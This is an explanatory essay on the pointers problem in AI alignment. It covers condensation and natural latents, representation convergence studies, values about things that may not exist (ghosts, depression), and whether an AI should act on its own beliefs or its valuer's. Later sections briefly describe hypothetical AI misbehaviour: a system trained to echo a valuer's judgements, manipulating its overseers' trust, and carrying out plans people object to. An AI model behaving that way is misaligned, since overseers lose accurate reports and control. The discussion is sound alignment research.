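Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is a rival account of which hidden variables different minds should agree on. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and fetch every notebook labelled with any of a visitor's questions. They aim to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, giving differential equations their own notebook reduces the text fetched,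 because someone who asks about both subjects would otherwise get the same material twice.

Ordinary compression also removes repetition, but it may produce an unreadable block of data that the clerks have to unpack in full to answer any question. Compression lacks the property that the follow-up essay *Condensation and Relevance* calls "local relevance", which lets people answer typical questions by looking at a small part of the information.

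*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic and the three word choices carry one bit each, for a total of four. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to read under three ways of filing them.

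| Question | Information in the answer | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If the topic is filed under all three words, the clerk never has to read more than the answer contains. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. According to Demski, Eisenstat proves that any two sets of latent variables that come close to perfect condensation of the same data must approximately correspond to each other. Two people who organize the same data well can therefore translate between their concepts.

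In this example the topic is also an exact natural latent, because each word reveals it and the words are otherwise independent. Condensation is more general because it allows many latents at once, each relevant to a different set of questions. It also includes leftover information, such as whether word 2 is "cat" or "dog", which is not a natural latent because only one word carries it. This generality is useful for a world model in which a forest, a tree and a branch each account for different observations. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is a single correct way to represent things. He adds that Eisenstat's mathematics currently has the same implication, so the two theories may differ more in motivation than in content.

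Some data cannot be condensed well by any system of notebooks. One example is two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they matched. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third, and no way of filing them lets every question be answered with the minimum amount of reading. Demski is also concerned that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and he finds the rule that clerks fetch every labelled notebook artificial and hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

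Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, is still looking for conditions loose enough to fit interesting data but strict enough to ensure agreement. His clearest example uses many biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, and each die is rolled for many observations. Anyone who condenses this data well should posit the biases of the dice, but he calls the example artificial. The strongest version of the theorem matches latents one to one, but it requires them to apply at clearly different scales. A tree and its branches may be too close in scale. Without that separation, each latent in one model corresponds to a small set of latents in the other, so a valuer's "tree" might translate only into some mixture of an AI's variables for trunk, crown and branches.

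Kirchner tried the scoring rule on small language models, with three methods of extracting features from their internal activity. Sparse autoencoders, which find features that are rarely active, scored highest on artificial data with known concepts, where they closed 86% of the gap between the score for filing each item separately and the best possible score. They also scored highest on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, scored highest when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. The score therefore depends on how well a method suits the data, but Kirchner did not test whether two good sets of features agree, which is what matters for translation.

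### Do trained networks converge?

Neither theory proves that an AI will use the variables the theory identifies. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect an AI to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between parts of the world, which suits a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest variable that every part encodes, which suits a system that must work when some of its inputs are missing. Wentworth's broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that most human concepts summarize the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts.

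In a 2024 paper that Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. An image model placed the pictures in one abstract space, and a language model placed the captions in another. For each picture and its caption, the researchers counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both spaces. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

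Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more items to choose neighbours from. For one image model and one language model, the original 1,024 items gave an overlap of 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. With 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. With more items available, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both matches are sensible. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items, so the models seem to share broad categories but organize the details differently. They also found that the gain in agreement from using stronger language models levels off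 for recent ones.

An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the chance level, which is less than one in a million here. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. That seems a valid objection to full convergence, but a valuer may need only some of the details.

A separate criticism concerns how researchers calculate similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many scores increase with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. If a network describes each item with d numbers and the test has n items, some common measures give unrelated representations a score roughly proportional to d/n. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that means 900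 comparisons, any of which could score highly by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, repeating the whole procedure, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, as did agreement about the distances between neighbouring items, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues interpret this remaining agreement as another sign of shared broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test.

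Other results are mixed. Schnaus and colleagues (2025) matched images to text without any paired examples, but Koepke and colleagues note that the sets of images were small and restricted. In *The Platonic Brain* (2026), Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues studied models of brain recordings from six people watching a television series. Models from which the researchers could decode more about the recordings agreed more with each other, and their overall structure agreed more with that of language models. Their agreement with vision models did not consistently improve, and neither did agreement about which items are neighbours across the different kinds of data. This last finding is hard to reconcile with Gröger's, in which agreement about neighbours was the part that held up. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that researchers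 can also raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models by choosing which images to use. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of tests they pass, instead of by a single score.

These studies bear only indirectly on translation, because they compare how models arrange many items, whereas the theorem about natural latents concerns whether one variable is a function of another. The overlap between two models' neighbours therefore doesn't establish whether a particular variable can be translated. An AI that sorted gloves mainly by their scuffs would disagree with a valuer about which gloves are neighbours, but someone could still read the colour from its model. Two other models might agree on nearly all neighbours and still differ on the one distinction the valuer cares about, such as the difference between a happy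 smile and a polite one.

The tests also mostly involve models of still images and text. An AI that acts for someone needs a model that predicts the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as "largely unexplored". A more direct experiment would train several of these models separately, try to read the same variable from each, and then change the scene so that the variable's usual signs no longer indicate its value.

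## Valued things that turn out not to exist

Some things people care about don't exist, so even a perfect method of translation could not match them to anything in an accurate model of the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts, and asks what an AI should do for that person if there are no ghosts. The answer depends on how many of the person's other values involve ghosts, and on whether the person would trust their own reaction to learning that ghosts don't exist.

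### Three people who care about ghosts

Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* starts with a simple version of the example and makes it harder in two steps. In the simple version, someone hopes that any ghosts are happy but also cares about many other things. If there are no ghosts, the term for ghosts in the person's utility function has the same value whatever the AI does. The term therefore doesn't affect which action is best, just as the stranger in Mumbai didn't affect the valuer's choice of lunch, and the AI can attend to the person's other concerns.

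Demski then imagines someone whose whole community tries to please the ghosts of its ancestors. This person explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what the ancestors want, so learning that there are no ghosts would matter a great deal. But it would pose no special problem for an AI if the person's beliefs already determined their response. This was true of the valuer in the earlier example from Jeffrey's theory, who had already given "there are no spirits" a desirability and could have divided that proposition into "there are no spirits and I tell the truth" and "there are no spirits and I lie". An AI that had learned these desirabilities could go on serving the valuer in a world without spirits.

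The hard case is a person who would not trust their own response to learning that the ghosts do not exist. They would not know what to do with themselves. They would eventually settle on something, but as they see it now, they have no reason to expect it to be good. An AI with a good model of them might predict exactly what they would settle on, but acting on that prediction would go against their present wishes. They want to think carefully, and with help, about a world without ghosts before anyone treats their conclusion as their values. More facts about ghosts or the person's psychology would not solve this, because both the AI and the person lack a standard for telling a good revision of the person's values from a bad one.

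Demski describes three revisions the person might make. They might keep their values and drop only the explanations that mention ghosts. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts, which would leave physical pleasure, beauty and some kinds of dancing, but not much attachment to truth or family. Or they might try to work out which values they would have held anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

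Few readers base their morals on ghosts, but more familiar things that people value could also turn out not to exist. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has argued that people's idea of conscious experience is a simplified, inaccurate model made by the brain, like the impression that white light is pure when it is a mixture of colours. If he is right, many people may also need to revise their idea of happiness, and it isn't obvious which revision they should trust.

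### Depression as a cause and as a network

Depression is a more ordinary example, and in some ways a harder one, because depressed people clearly suffer. On the traditional account, depression is an underlying condition that causes its symptoms. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* compares this to a tumour that makes someone cough up blood. *Psychiatric comorbidity* describes the statistical version, in which a latent variable produces all the symptoms and the symptoms don't directly affect each other. In this model, poor sleep and tiredness go together because depression causes both. If we knew exactly how depressed someone was, knowing how they slept wouldn't help us predict how tired they were.

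*A network theory of mental disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) sets out a rival theory, in which disorders arise from direct interactions between symptoms. Insomnia, for example, can cause fatigue, which makes it hard to concentrate, and poor concentration leads to low mood and self-reproach, which may disturb sleep again. On this theory, no separate underlying condition causes the symptoms. In a commentary on the paper, Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) write that symptoms are related to a disorder as parts to a whole, so insomnia belongs to depression roughly as a wheel belongs to a car.

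Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, turned this idea into a model that a computer can run. Each of 14 symptoms is either on (1) or off (0). At each step, symptom i receives an amount of activation A from the symptoms that were on at the previous step, and it comes on with probability P:

A = c × (the sum of the weights of i's links to symptoms that were on)

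P = 1 / [1 + exp(b − A)]

Here b is the threshold for symptom i, and c sets how strongly connected the whole network is. Suppose fatigue has a threshold of 3, and insomnia and low mood are both on, each linked to fatigue with a weight of 1. Fatigue then comes on with a probability of 0.20 if c is 0.8, and 0.73 if c is 2. With no other symptoms on, the probability is 0.05 in either case.

Cramer and her co-authors estimated the weights and thresholds from interviews in which 8,973 twins reported their symptoms from the previous year. They then ran the model for 10,000 steps, starting with every symptom off. With c at 0.8, no more than seven symptoms were on at once in the plotted part of the run, and a burst of seven died away without help. With c at 1.1, more symptoms came on, but the network still recovered quickly. With c at 2, it soon filled with symptoms and never recovered. According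 to *Modeling brain, symptom, and behavior in the winds of change*, a person who has become depressed tends to remain so until the stress that triggered the change falls well below its original level. Symptoms that sustain each other would explain this.

### The evidence for each account

The strict version of the common-cause account looks doubtful. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* reports Fried's argument that it is implausible to treat the symptoms of depression as independent, because insomnia can obviously cause fatigue. *Transdiagnostic Network Mapping of Psychopathology in Daily Life* reports that, despite much research, there is little evidence that neurobiological factors predict or explain specific disorders. In *The Small World of Psychopathology*, the distances between disorders in a network of symptoms correlated with how often people have both disorders, as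 expected if symptoms spread along the network's links.

The network theory is far from proven. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* points out that supporters justify reading the links as causal partly by saying that it makes sense, and intuition may not be a reliable guide to causes. The simulation shows that a network could behave like depression, but not that anyone's depression works this way. Its weights come from comparing different people, while the theory is about changes within one person. This gap seems to matter, because *The network approach to psychopathology*, which followed people diagnosed with psychosis, found that their networks varied substantially. It also found no strong evidence that network structure was associated with relapse. The theory is supposed to cover psychosis as well as depression. In a survey reported in *Mental Health Professionals' Attitudes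 Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, clinicians largely agreed that symptoms form networks but disagreed about whether the theory explains what causes disorders.

Data about which symptoms occur together may not settle the question. In 2018 the statistician Maarten Marsman and colleagues showed that network models of this type are broadly equivalent to standard latent-variable models, although matching a given network may take several latent variables. An intervention would be more informative. If a doctor cures only the insomnia, the other symptoms should improve according to the network theory but not according to the strict common-cause account. However, few treatments change exactly one symptom.

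### A convenience or a claim about what exists

People have good reasons to use a single variable for depression even if the network theory is true. Linking 14 symptoms directly to one another takes 91 links, while linking each of them to one latent variable takes 14. Demski says we tend to prefer a model with a latent variable if it fits the data at least as well, has a shorter description and doesn't take too long to run. Evolution probably favoured brains that posit variables for similar reasons. These reasons apply even if the variable doesn't correspond to anything that exists.

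A person can also use the same variable to make a claim about the world. In that case, as Demski explains, they believe in an extra fact that could logically have been different while everything else stayed the same. To tell the two uses apart, we can ask the person whether someone with no symptoms could still be depressed. They should say no if they use "depression" only to summarize symptoms, because the word would have nothing left to describe, but they can say yes if they think of depression as being like a tumour, which may be present before it causes symptoms.

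Two people may agree about every patient they have met and still want different things when they say they want depression gone. One may use the word as a summary of symptoms, in which case removing the symptoms is enough, while the other means an underlying condition, which an AI might leave untouched even if it removed the symptoms. Most people who want a friend's depression to end have never had to choose between these views, so their values may not determine which outcome the AI should aim for.

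A variable introduced for convenience can also turn out to refer to something real. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (Stern, 2013) describes how critics objected to Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic account of heat because nobody could observe atoms directly. In 1905 Einstein used the theory to explain why small particles visibly jitter in a fluid, which no other theory explained well. An AI that discarded every variable it could do without might therefore discard something real.

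Demski supposes that people cannot hold the whole network of symptoms in their heads, and that an AI understands the network in detail but has no variable for depression. The AI should neither use the cruder human model nor try to convince people that depression has been cured. It needs some way to decide what in its own model the request to cure depression refers to.

### What a word refers to when its theory is wrong

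Philosophers have faced a similar question about scientific terms. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis proposed replacing a term with a blank in all of a theory's statements that use it. The term refers to whatever would make those statements true if it filled the blank. Most theories are partly wrong, so Lewis allowed that if nothing makes all the statements true, the term can refer to whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough.

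Two examples from the history of science show the difference this makes. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. No such fluid exists, but the random motion of molecules does most of what people said heat did, such as warming hands and making metal expand. Scientists therefore kept the word "heat" and changed their explanation of it. Chemists of the same period thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Burning takes up oxygen, so the most obvious candidate for phlogiston is absorbed rather than released, and chemists abandoned the word.

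On Lewis's test, depression seems to be more like heat. Its symptoms sustain each other, last for weeks, make people miserable and can respond to treatment. This cluster of symptoms fits most of what people say about depression, except that it is not a separate cause of the symptoms. Ancestral ghosts are more like phlogiston, because nothing comes close to being a dead relative who watches the living and takes offence.

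But which thing is "closest" depends on which statements matter most. Suppose someone believes their grandmother's ghost moves the curtains and makes the floorboards creak. A draught does both, so it may be the best match for the predictions the person makes with the word "ghost". But the person wants their grandmother to be happy, and that wish doesn't carry over to a draught. When the aim is to serve someone's values, the statements that matter most are the ones that explain why they care, and Lewis's procedure does not pick those out.

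*Conceptual Engineering* gives a related example, in which gardeners and artists share two words for soil. Where they live, all clay soil is dark and all sandy soil is light, so they never disagree. If someone brings them light-coloured clay, the gardeners classify it by how it drains and the artists by its colour. Their past use of the words does not show which group is right, because the two groups used the words for different purposes that had always led them to sort soil the same way.

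Sometimes two things fit a word about equally well. Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) gives the example of Newton's "mass". The word could refer to what physicists now call rest mass, which does not depend on speed, or to relativistic mass, which increases with speed. An object with a rest mass of 3 kilograms has a relativistic mass of 5 kilograms at 80% of the speed of light. Field argued that nothing in Newton's usage favours either one, so the word partially refers to both. A sentence containing it is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

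"Depressed" may work this way if the network theory is right.

| Reading of "depressed" | Strongly connected network, no symptoms today | Weakly connected network, seven symptoms today |
|---|---|---|
| Has many symptoms now | No | Yes |
| Has a network prone to fill with symptoms | Yes | No |

A treatment that relieves symptoms and weakens the links between them reduces depression on either reading, so an AI can offer it without deciding what "depression" means. A drug that suppresses symptoms but leaves the links unchanged reduces depression on only one reading. Field's theory shows that the patient's words leave open whether the AI should recommend that drug, but it doesn't settle the question.

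### Keeping the value or moving it

The least intrusive response to a missing variable is to leave the person's utility function as it is. This works well enough for someone who merely hopes that ghosts are happy. It also gives sensible advice when the AI is not quite certain that spirits don't exist. By the earlier numbers, an offering is worth about 6.7 units to the valuer if there are spirits. An AI that puts the probability of spirits at one in a thousand would value the offering at about 0.007 units, and would burn incense if it cost less than that.

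However, if there are no ghosts, someone must decide whether the value is unsatisfied or void. The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Peter Strawson disagreed similarly about "the present king of France is bald". Russell held that it is false because there is no such king, while Strawson held that the question of its truth does not arise. The valuer gave contented spirits a desirability of 10 and no spirits a desirability of 2. An AI able to build contented artificial ancestors might count doing so as a gain of 8 if it treated the value as unsatisfied, but would see no gain if it treated the value as void. The valuer might be delighted or horrified by artificial ancestors, and we cannot learn which from either theory of language. For depression, treating the value as void is plainly wrong, because a discovery about how symptoms are connected would leave patients untreated.

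Moving the value to the nearest real thing suits depression better. On Demski's reading, Wentworth's approach also recommends this, since the AI looks for the most faithful translation and then serves the translated values. Demski objects that the most faithful translation may still be bad. He would prefer an AI that fails gracefully in that case, and wants this to follow from how we define its goal rather than from an extra rule. The draught shows why this matters, because a search for the best match returns something even when every match is poor.

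Another option is to serve the reasons behind the value. Someone might burn incense for the ghosts, but also because their neighbours do, or because they like the smell. Once we rule out any benefit to ghosts, some of these other reasons may point to things the person values. Similarly, people want depression gone largely because it brings misery, lost work and a risk of suicide, and an AI could reduce all of these without having a word for depression.

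This seems the best of the three for values that people hold for the sake of something else, but it fits poorly with values that they hold for their own sake. A widow who prays that her husband is at peace may find comfort in praying, but she wants him to be at peace. An AI that gave her a pill for comfort instead would be offering something like the experience machine. People's reasons for holding a value may also involve further latent variables that turn out not to exist, in which case the AI faces the same choice again.

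### The reply from shard theory

Shard theory describes a person's values as many separate influences on their decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. Some of its supporters think the ghost problem is mostly contrived. A few shards may take ghosts as an input, but the ones that make someone protect their family probably don't, whatever the person says about ancestors. When the person stops believing in ghosts, those shards keep working as before.

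This is a good reply to the worry that a single false belief could leave someone with no values. The reasons people give for being honest may not be what makes them honest, and many people who leave a religion seem to treat their families much as they did before. It also suggests that an AI should not take a person's moral explanations too literally when it works out which of their values depend on which beliefs.

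This reply helps less if the person distrusts their own reaction. The surviving shards may include some that the belief in ghosts produced, such as a habit of blaming sick people for offending their ancestors. Shard theory predicts that the person will still have values after losing the belief, but the person wants to know which ones to keep. The reply also doesn't help with depression, where the concern really is about the variable itself.

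### Reporting failure

Wentworth accepts that translation sometimes fails, as it does for ghosts. He thinks the problem is probably solvable if we allow for "error cases", in which the method returns no match instead of a wrong one. If human concepts are as natural as he expects, such cases should be fairly rare. An AI could then serve most of a person's values directly and ask about the rest.

This is safer than guessing, but the AI needs a rule for when to report an error. Matches between real models are usually approximate, as the results on natural latents showed, and there is no particular degree of mismatch at which translation fails. A strict threshold would have the AI asking about depression, trees and nearly everything else, while a loose one would let it serve the draught. The AI should also be able to report that it has found two good candidates, as in Field's example of mass,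 because it would then need to ask a different question than if it had found none.

Asking neutrally is also hard. Demski supposes that the person who wants depression gone cannot follow the full explanation of what the AI has found, so the AI has to simplify it, and different simplifications may produce different answers. The believer in ancestral ghosts is in a worse position, because they have already said they would not trust their first answer. Wentworth concedes that there is no obviously correct way to handle the error cases, and that the best solution would need progress in philosophy as well as a method of translation.

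Demski suggests that the AI should learn how people think such revisions ought to go, rather than how they actually go. People have revised their ideas about heat, disease and the heavens before, and they still wanted to keep warm and stay well. By people's own standards for revision, the right answer might be to keep the word "depression" with a new account of what it means, or to drop it and restate the value in terms of the symptoms and their links. People may disagree about these standards too. Some decisions don't depend on the answer. Treating a patient's insomnia is worthwhile whether depression is a cause, a network or just a useful summary, and a believer who needs years to decide what honesty means without the ancestors will still want their children fed.

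## Whose beliefs an AI should use

An AI that knows what someone values still needs beliefs about the world to predict the effects of its actions. It can use that person's world model, which may predict poorly, or its own, which may lack the variables the person cares about. *The Pointers Problem* describes this as a choice between two bad options. Better engineering won't remove the difficulty, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't choose the person's.

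### Keeping the AI's beliefs

Wentworth would have the AI keep its own beliefs and translate the utility function. This takes three steps:

- Infer u, the valuer's utility as a function of their latent variables X.
- For each variable that u depends on, find the function f of the AI's own variables Y that corresponds to it.
- Take the action a that maximizes E_AI[u(f(Y)) | do(a)], an average under the AI's world model.

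The valuer supplies the goal, and the AI makes all the predictions. If the valuer's variables are translated well into the AI's model, the valuer gets the full benefit of the AI's knowledge. The procedure assumes that these variables have counterparts in that model, but some don't. It also assumes that someone can separate the valuer's utilities from their beliefs.

Separating the villager's beliefs from their values is hard because the detour around the cursed field fitted both a 10% chance of a harm of 129 and a 50% chance of a harm of 25.8. Suppose the AI finds ticks in the long grass and estimates a 10% chance that crossing will make the children ill. Apart from that risk, the road is still 10 units worse than the path.

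| What the villager believes and values | Expected harm by the AI's beliefs | Expected harm by the villager's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a harm of 129 | 12.9 (take the road) | 12.9 (take the road) |
| 50% chance of a harm of 25.8 | 2.6 (cross the field) | 12.9 (take the road) |

An AI that keeps its own beliefs has to find out which row is true, and it can't learn this from the villager's route. An AI that uses the villager's beliefs along with their utilities gets the same answer either way. Demski pointed out this advantage in *Policy Alignment* (2018). But if the villager is wrong about the 50%, the AI repeats the mistake.

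### Using the valuer's prior

Demski's main argument is that an AI could know someone's utility function exactly, maximize it according to its own beliefs, and still do things that the person has good reason to reject. In his example, an AI expects a plan to have many good consequences, people expect it to have many bad ones, and there is no time to test who is right. The AI goes ahead because it believes the plan serves human values. He later gave the example of an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. People who doubt this would not want the AI to make plans based on it, however well it understood their values.

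He proposes that the AI, having seen evidence e, should instead take the action a that maximizes

E_V[u(X) | the AI's rule is to do a when it sees e]

E_V is an average under the valuer's beliefs, which start from the valuer's prior but are updated on the AI's evidence. In most cases, this means updating that prior on everything the AI has observed, including things the valuer may never see.

Suppose the AI is considering whether to drain a marsh, which is worth 10 to the valuer if it works and −10 if it fails. The valuer's prior gives the plan a 30% chance of working. A forecasting program trained on past drainage projects predicts success, and the AI's own probability is 95%. If the valuer's prior expects such a program to predict success for 95% of the plans that would work and 10% of those that would fail, then

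P(works | prediction) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.285 / 0.355 ≈ 0.80

and draining the marsh is worth about 6.1. If the valuer's prior treats the program's predictions as worthless, the probability stays at 30% and the plan is worth −4.

An AI with its own beliefs would drain the marsh in both cases. If the valuer would trust the program, an AI with the valuer's prior would drain it too, and Demski concludes that using that prior loses nothing. This is slightly too strong, because the probabilities still differ: 95% for the AI's own beliefs and 80% for the valuer's. If failure were worth −50 instead of −10, the plan would be worth 7 by the AI's beliefs and about −1.8 by the valuer's. But the two will tend to agree as evidence accumulates, provided the valuer's prior allows the evidence to count.

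A commenter on *Policy Alignment* objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if it can't explain how it knows and the person would disapprove. Demski replied that a person who thinks the AI's beliefs about lotteries are reliable will want it to buy tickets in such cases, but someone with good reason to think those beliefs are unreliable has no reason to want an AI that acts on them.

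The commenter considers an AI aligned if it optimizes the right utility function well. Demski also wants the person to have grounds for trusting it, so even an AI with perfect beliefs would fall short if nobody could tell they were perfect. Demski's standard seems safer while people can't verify an AI's beliefs, but it gives a worse result whenever the AI is right and can't show it. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what people would approve. This is sensible when there is time to ask, but in Demski's example there isn't.

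The AI also needs its own beliefs about the valuer's prior and utilities, and these can be wrong. Demski thinks this is less dangerous than relying on the AI's beliefs for everything, because an AI that knows people would strongly object to a plan will not carry it out. A bigger practical difficulty is that the evidence e may include large amounts of data that no human could interpret, so the valuer's prior may be useless for interpreting it. Demski suggests having the AI choose among compact descriptions of its policy that people can understand, but admits that this isn't entirely satisfactory.

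### When human beliefs are poor

One objection is that people believe many false things, so an AI that shares the villager's prior may avoid fields because it believes they are cursed. Part of Demski's reply is that a prior is only a starting point. Someone whose beliefs are nearly all false may still be able to learn almost anything, and an AI with the same prior could learn it much sooner.

This doesn't help if the prior is unreasonable, as when someone starts out certain of a curse. So Demski adds that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than one extracted from their behaviour or brains. He calls this the human prior in the normative sense, and thinks learning it is as much a part of alignment as learning values.

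This answers the objection, but it makes the prior much harder to find. The villager's reflective prior might give curses a small probability or none, and their daily walks are poor evidence for deciding which. The AI would need a standard for good reflection, which it also lacked when a believer in ancestral ghosts distrusted their own reaction to losing the belief. Designers might also assume that people would, on reflection, believe whatever the AI believes. The AI would then be acting on its own beliefs again while appearing to defer to theirs.

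### Tracking a variable better than the valuer does

Demski has also proposed a standard that lets the AI's model and estimates differ from the valuer's. The AI's estimate of a latent variable should be one that the valuer would expect to track the variable's true value, ideally better than the valuer's own estimate does.

His example is a psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology, and has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed someone is. They can do so even if they think of depression as a single hidden condition and couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory.

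Suppose a valuer judges correctly whether someone is depressed 70% of the time, the AI does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is

(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.66

of the time. Now suppose the developers reward the AI for agreeing with the valuer, and that it can learn to predict the valuer's judgements perfectly.

| What the AI reports | Agreement with the valuer | Correct |
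|---|---|---|
| Its best estimate of whether the person is depressed | 66% | 90% |
| Its prediction of what the valuer will say | 100% | 70% |

Training will favour the second kind of report, which includes all of the valuer's errors. But the valuer and the honest AI disagree in 34% of cases, and the AI is right in about four-fifths of those (0.27 / 0.34). A valuer who accepted these figures would want the AI to act on its own estimate, even though they would think that estimate wrong about a third of the time.

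The difficulty is how the valuer could learn these figures, since nobody observes depression directly. One way is to add another judge. If judges with accuracies p and q err independently, and agree a fraction g of the time, then

2g − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose a doctor agrees with the valuer 62% of the time and with the AI 74% of the time. The left-hand side is then 0.32 for the valuer and the AI, 0.24 for the valuer and the doctor, and 0.48 for the AI and the doctor. For the AI, (2p − 1)² is 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its accuracy is 90% if all three do better than chance. The same method gives 80% for the doctor and 70% for the valuer, without checking any diagnoses against the truth.

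However, this calculation works only if the errors are independent. An AI trained to copy the doctor would agree with her every time and with the valuer 62% of the time, so the calculation would rate both the AI and the doctor as 100% accurate. The test could realistically fail this way, because AI models learn much of what they know from human judgements.

Demski also requires the correlation to be robust. An AI that accurately diagnoses depression from questionnaires would become inaccurate if it began coaching patients on their answers. The valuer's belief that the AI tracks the truth is itself an estimate, which a capable AI could manipulate. Demski's valuer can examine the AI's design as well as its results, and check whether it is trying to fool them, but this helps only as far as people can understand the design.

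If depression is really a network of symptoms, it is also unclear what the 90% measures. Demski accepts this and says it is up to people to decide what would count as a more accurate model of a variable that may not objectively exist. His standard therefore works best where people already agree what would show that one judge is better than another.

### A fixed ontology within a changing model

In Wentworth's set-up, the valuer has one world model. Kosoy's review of *The Pointers Problem* argues that the main thing missing is that people learn, so any fixed model they have is better seen as a prior over many more detailed models. It is then less puzzling that someone's utility function refers to variables in a model that turns out to be wrong, as long as the function also applies to the other models in their prior.

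To ensure this, Kosoy starts with an ontological model, which consists of

- S_ont, a set of states, with a starting state s0_ont
- A and O, the sets of actions and observations
- T_ont: S_ont × A → □(S_ont × O), a transition rule
- r: S_ont → ℝ, a reward for each state

The transition rule T_ont is deliberately underspecified. It gives a closed convex set of probability distributions (denoted by □) over the next state and observation, whereas an ordinary rule gives only one distribution. In an example from *Crisp supra decision processes*, a species has a 20% chance of extinction without intervention if 25% of its habitat is connected, and an 8% chance if 50% is. The conservationists know only that connectivity is somewhere in between, so their model allows any extinction probability from 8% to 20%.

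Such sets belong to infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with others. She explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the theory is meant for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent generally judges a plan by the worst distribution in the set, which here means planning for a 20% risk.

Each hypothesis in the valuer's prior then has its own states S, starting state s0 and transition rule T, plus an interpretation map

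ι: S → S_ont

that says which ontological state each detailed state counts as. The map must take s0 to s0_ont. It must also respect the transition rules, so that whatever T predicts, once translated through ι, is something T_ont allows. The reward of a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)).

Suppose S_ont contains only "surviving" and "extinct", with rewards of 1 and 0. One hypothesis might describe the species by its exact population. Its map sends 0 to "extinct" and every other number to "surviving", so a population of 37 has a reward of 1. Another hypothesis might describe genes and food webs, and would need its own map. The agent can switch hypotheses as evidence comes in, and its reward function stays defined.

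Much depends on how loose T_ont is. A population of two probably has more than a 20% chance of dying out, so the conservationists' range would exclude a realistic population model. A range from 0 to 1 would allow it. Kosoy notes that the ontological model has to be underspecified for the agent to learn anything beyond it. Assumptions about the uncertainty matter as well as the range. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) shows, for a similar kind of model, that different assumptions lead to different policies and values.

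The ontological model never changes. If S_ont has states for contented and discontented spirits but none for a world without spirits, every hypothesis must interpret the world as containing one kind or the other. Kosoy's model therefore explains how values can survive discoveries about things the valuer's ontology already includes, which covers much ordinary learning. It doesn't cover cases where someone has to revise the list of things they care about.

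### Rewards that nobody sees

Under Kosoy's model, two hypotheses could predict the same observations but imply different interpretations of them, and she leaves open what an agent can learn in that case. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an earlier example of this problem. An agent has two actions and observes the same thing whichever it takes. Under one hypothesis, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. If the agent starts out thinking the hypotheses equally likely, it will earn an average of 0.5 per step forever, while an agent that knew which hypothesis was true would earn 1, a gap that learning theorists call regret.

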